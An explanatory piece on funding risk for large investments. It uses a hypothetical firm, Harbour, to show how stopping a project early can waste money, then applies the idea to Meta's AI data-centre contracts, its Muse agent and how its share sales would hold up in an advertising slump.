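A large investment can fail because its owner runs out of money before it pays off. Suppose Harbour's robots need $20 million a year for five years and would then earn $30 million a year for ten years. At the end of the second year, advertising falls and lenders refuse to help. Harbour stops after spending $40 million, and its shareholders lose almost all of it, although the finished project would have earned $300 million.

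Meta would face a similar problem if advertising fell in 2027. Zuckerberg expects its AI agent, Muse, to become highly profitable within several years, but $121 billion of contract payments fall due in 2027. Advertising could weaken well before anyone knows whether people will pay for Muse. A half-finished data centre earns nothing, so stopping early can waste more money than finishing it or never starting it.

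Contracts could also make Meta cut the wrong things. If it needed cash quickly, it might lay off the people who could make its servers useful and keep paying for the servers. Meta did a mild version of this in May 2026, when it laid off staff to help pay for AI infrastructure.

A slump of about a year would probably delay AI spending rather than halt it. Both companies have enough savings to continue at a slower pace, and Meta emerged from the slump of 2022 with its AI programme intact. A slump of two or three years would be more dangerous, especially if lenders had also withdrawn. Amazon and Microsoft, which get most of their income from businesses other than advertising, might be able to keep building. Meta would then have to choose between selling shares at a low price and falling behind.

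Raising money early reduces this risk, and Meta has started to do so. If it also sells all $60 billion of the Class C shares it has described, the three sales would cover its shortfall in a 20% advertising slump for more than two and a half years at 2026 spending levels. At the higher level that analysts' industry forecasts suggest for 2027, the money would last less than eleven months.
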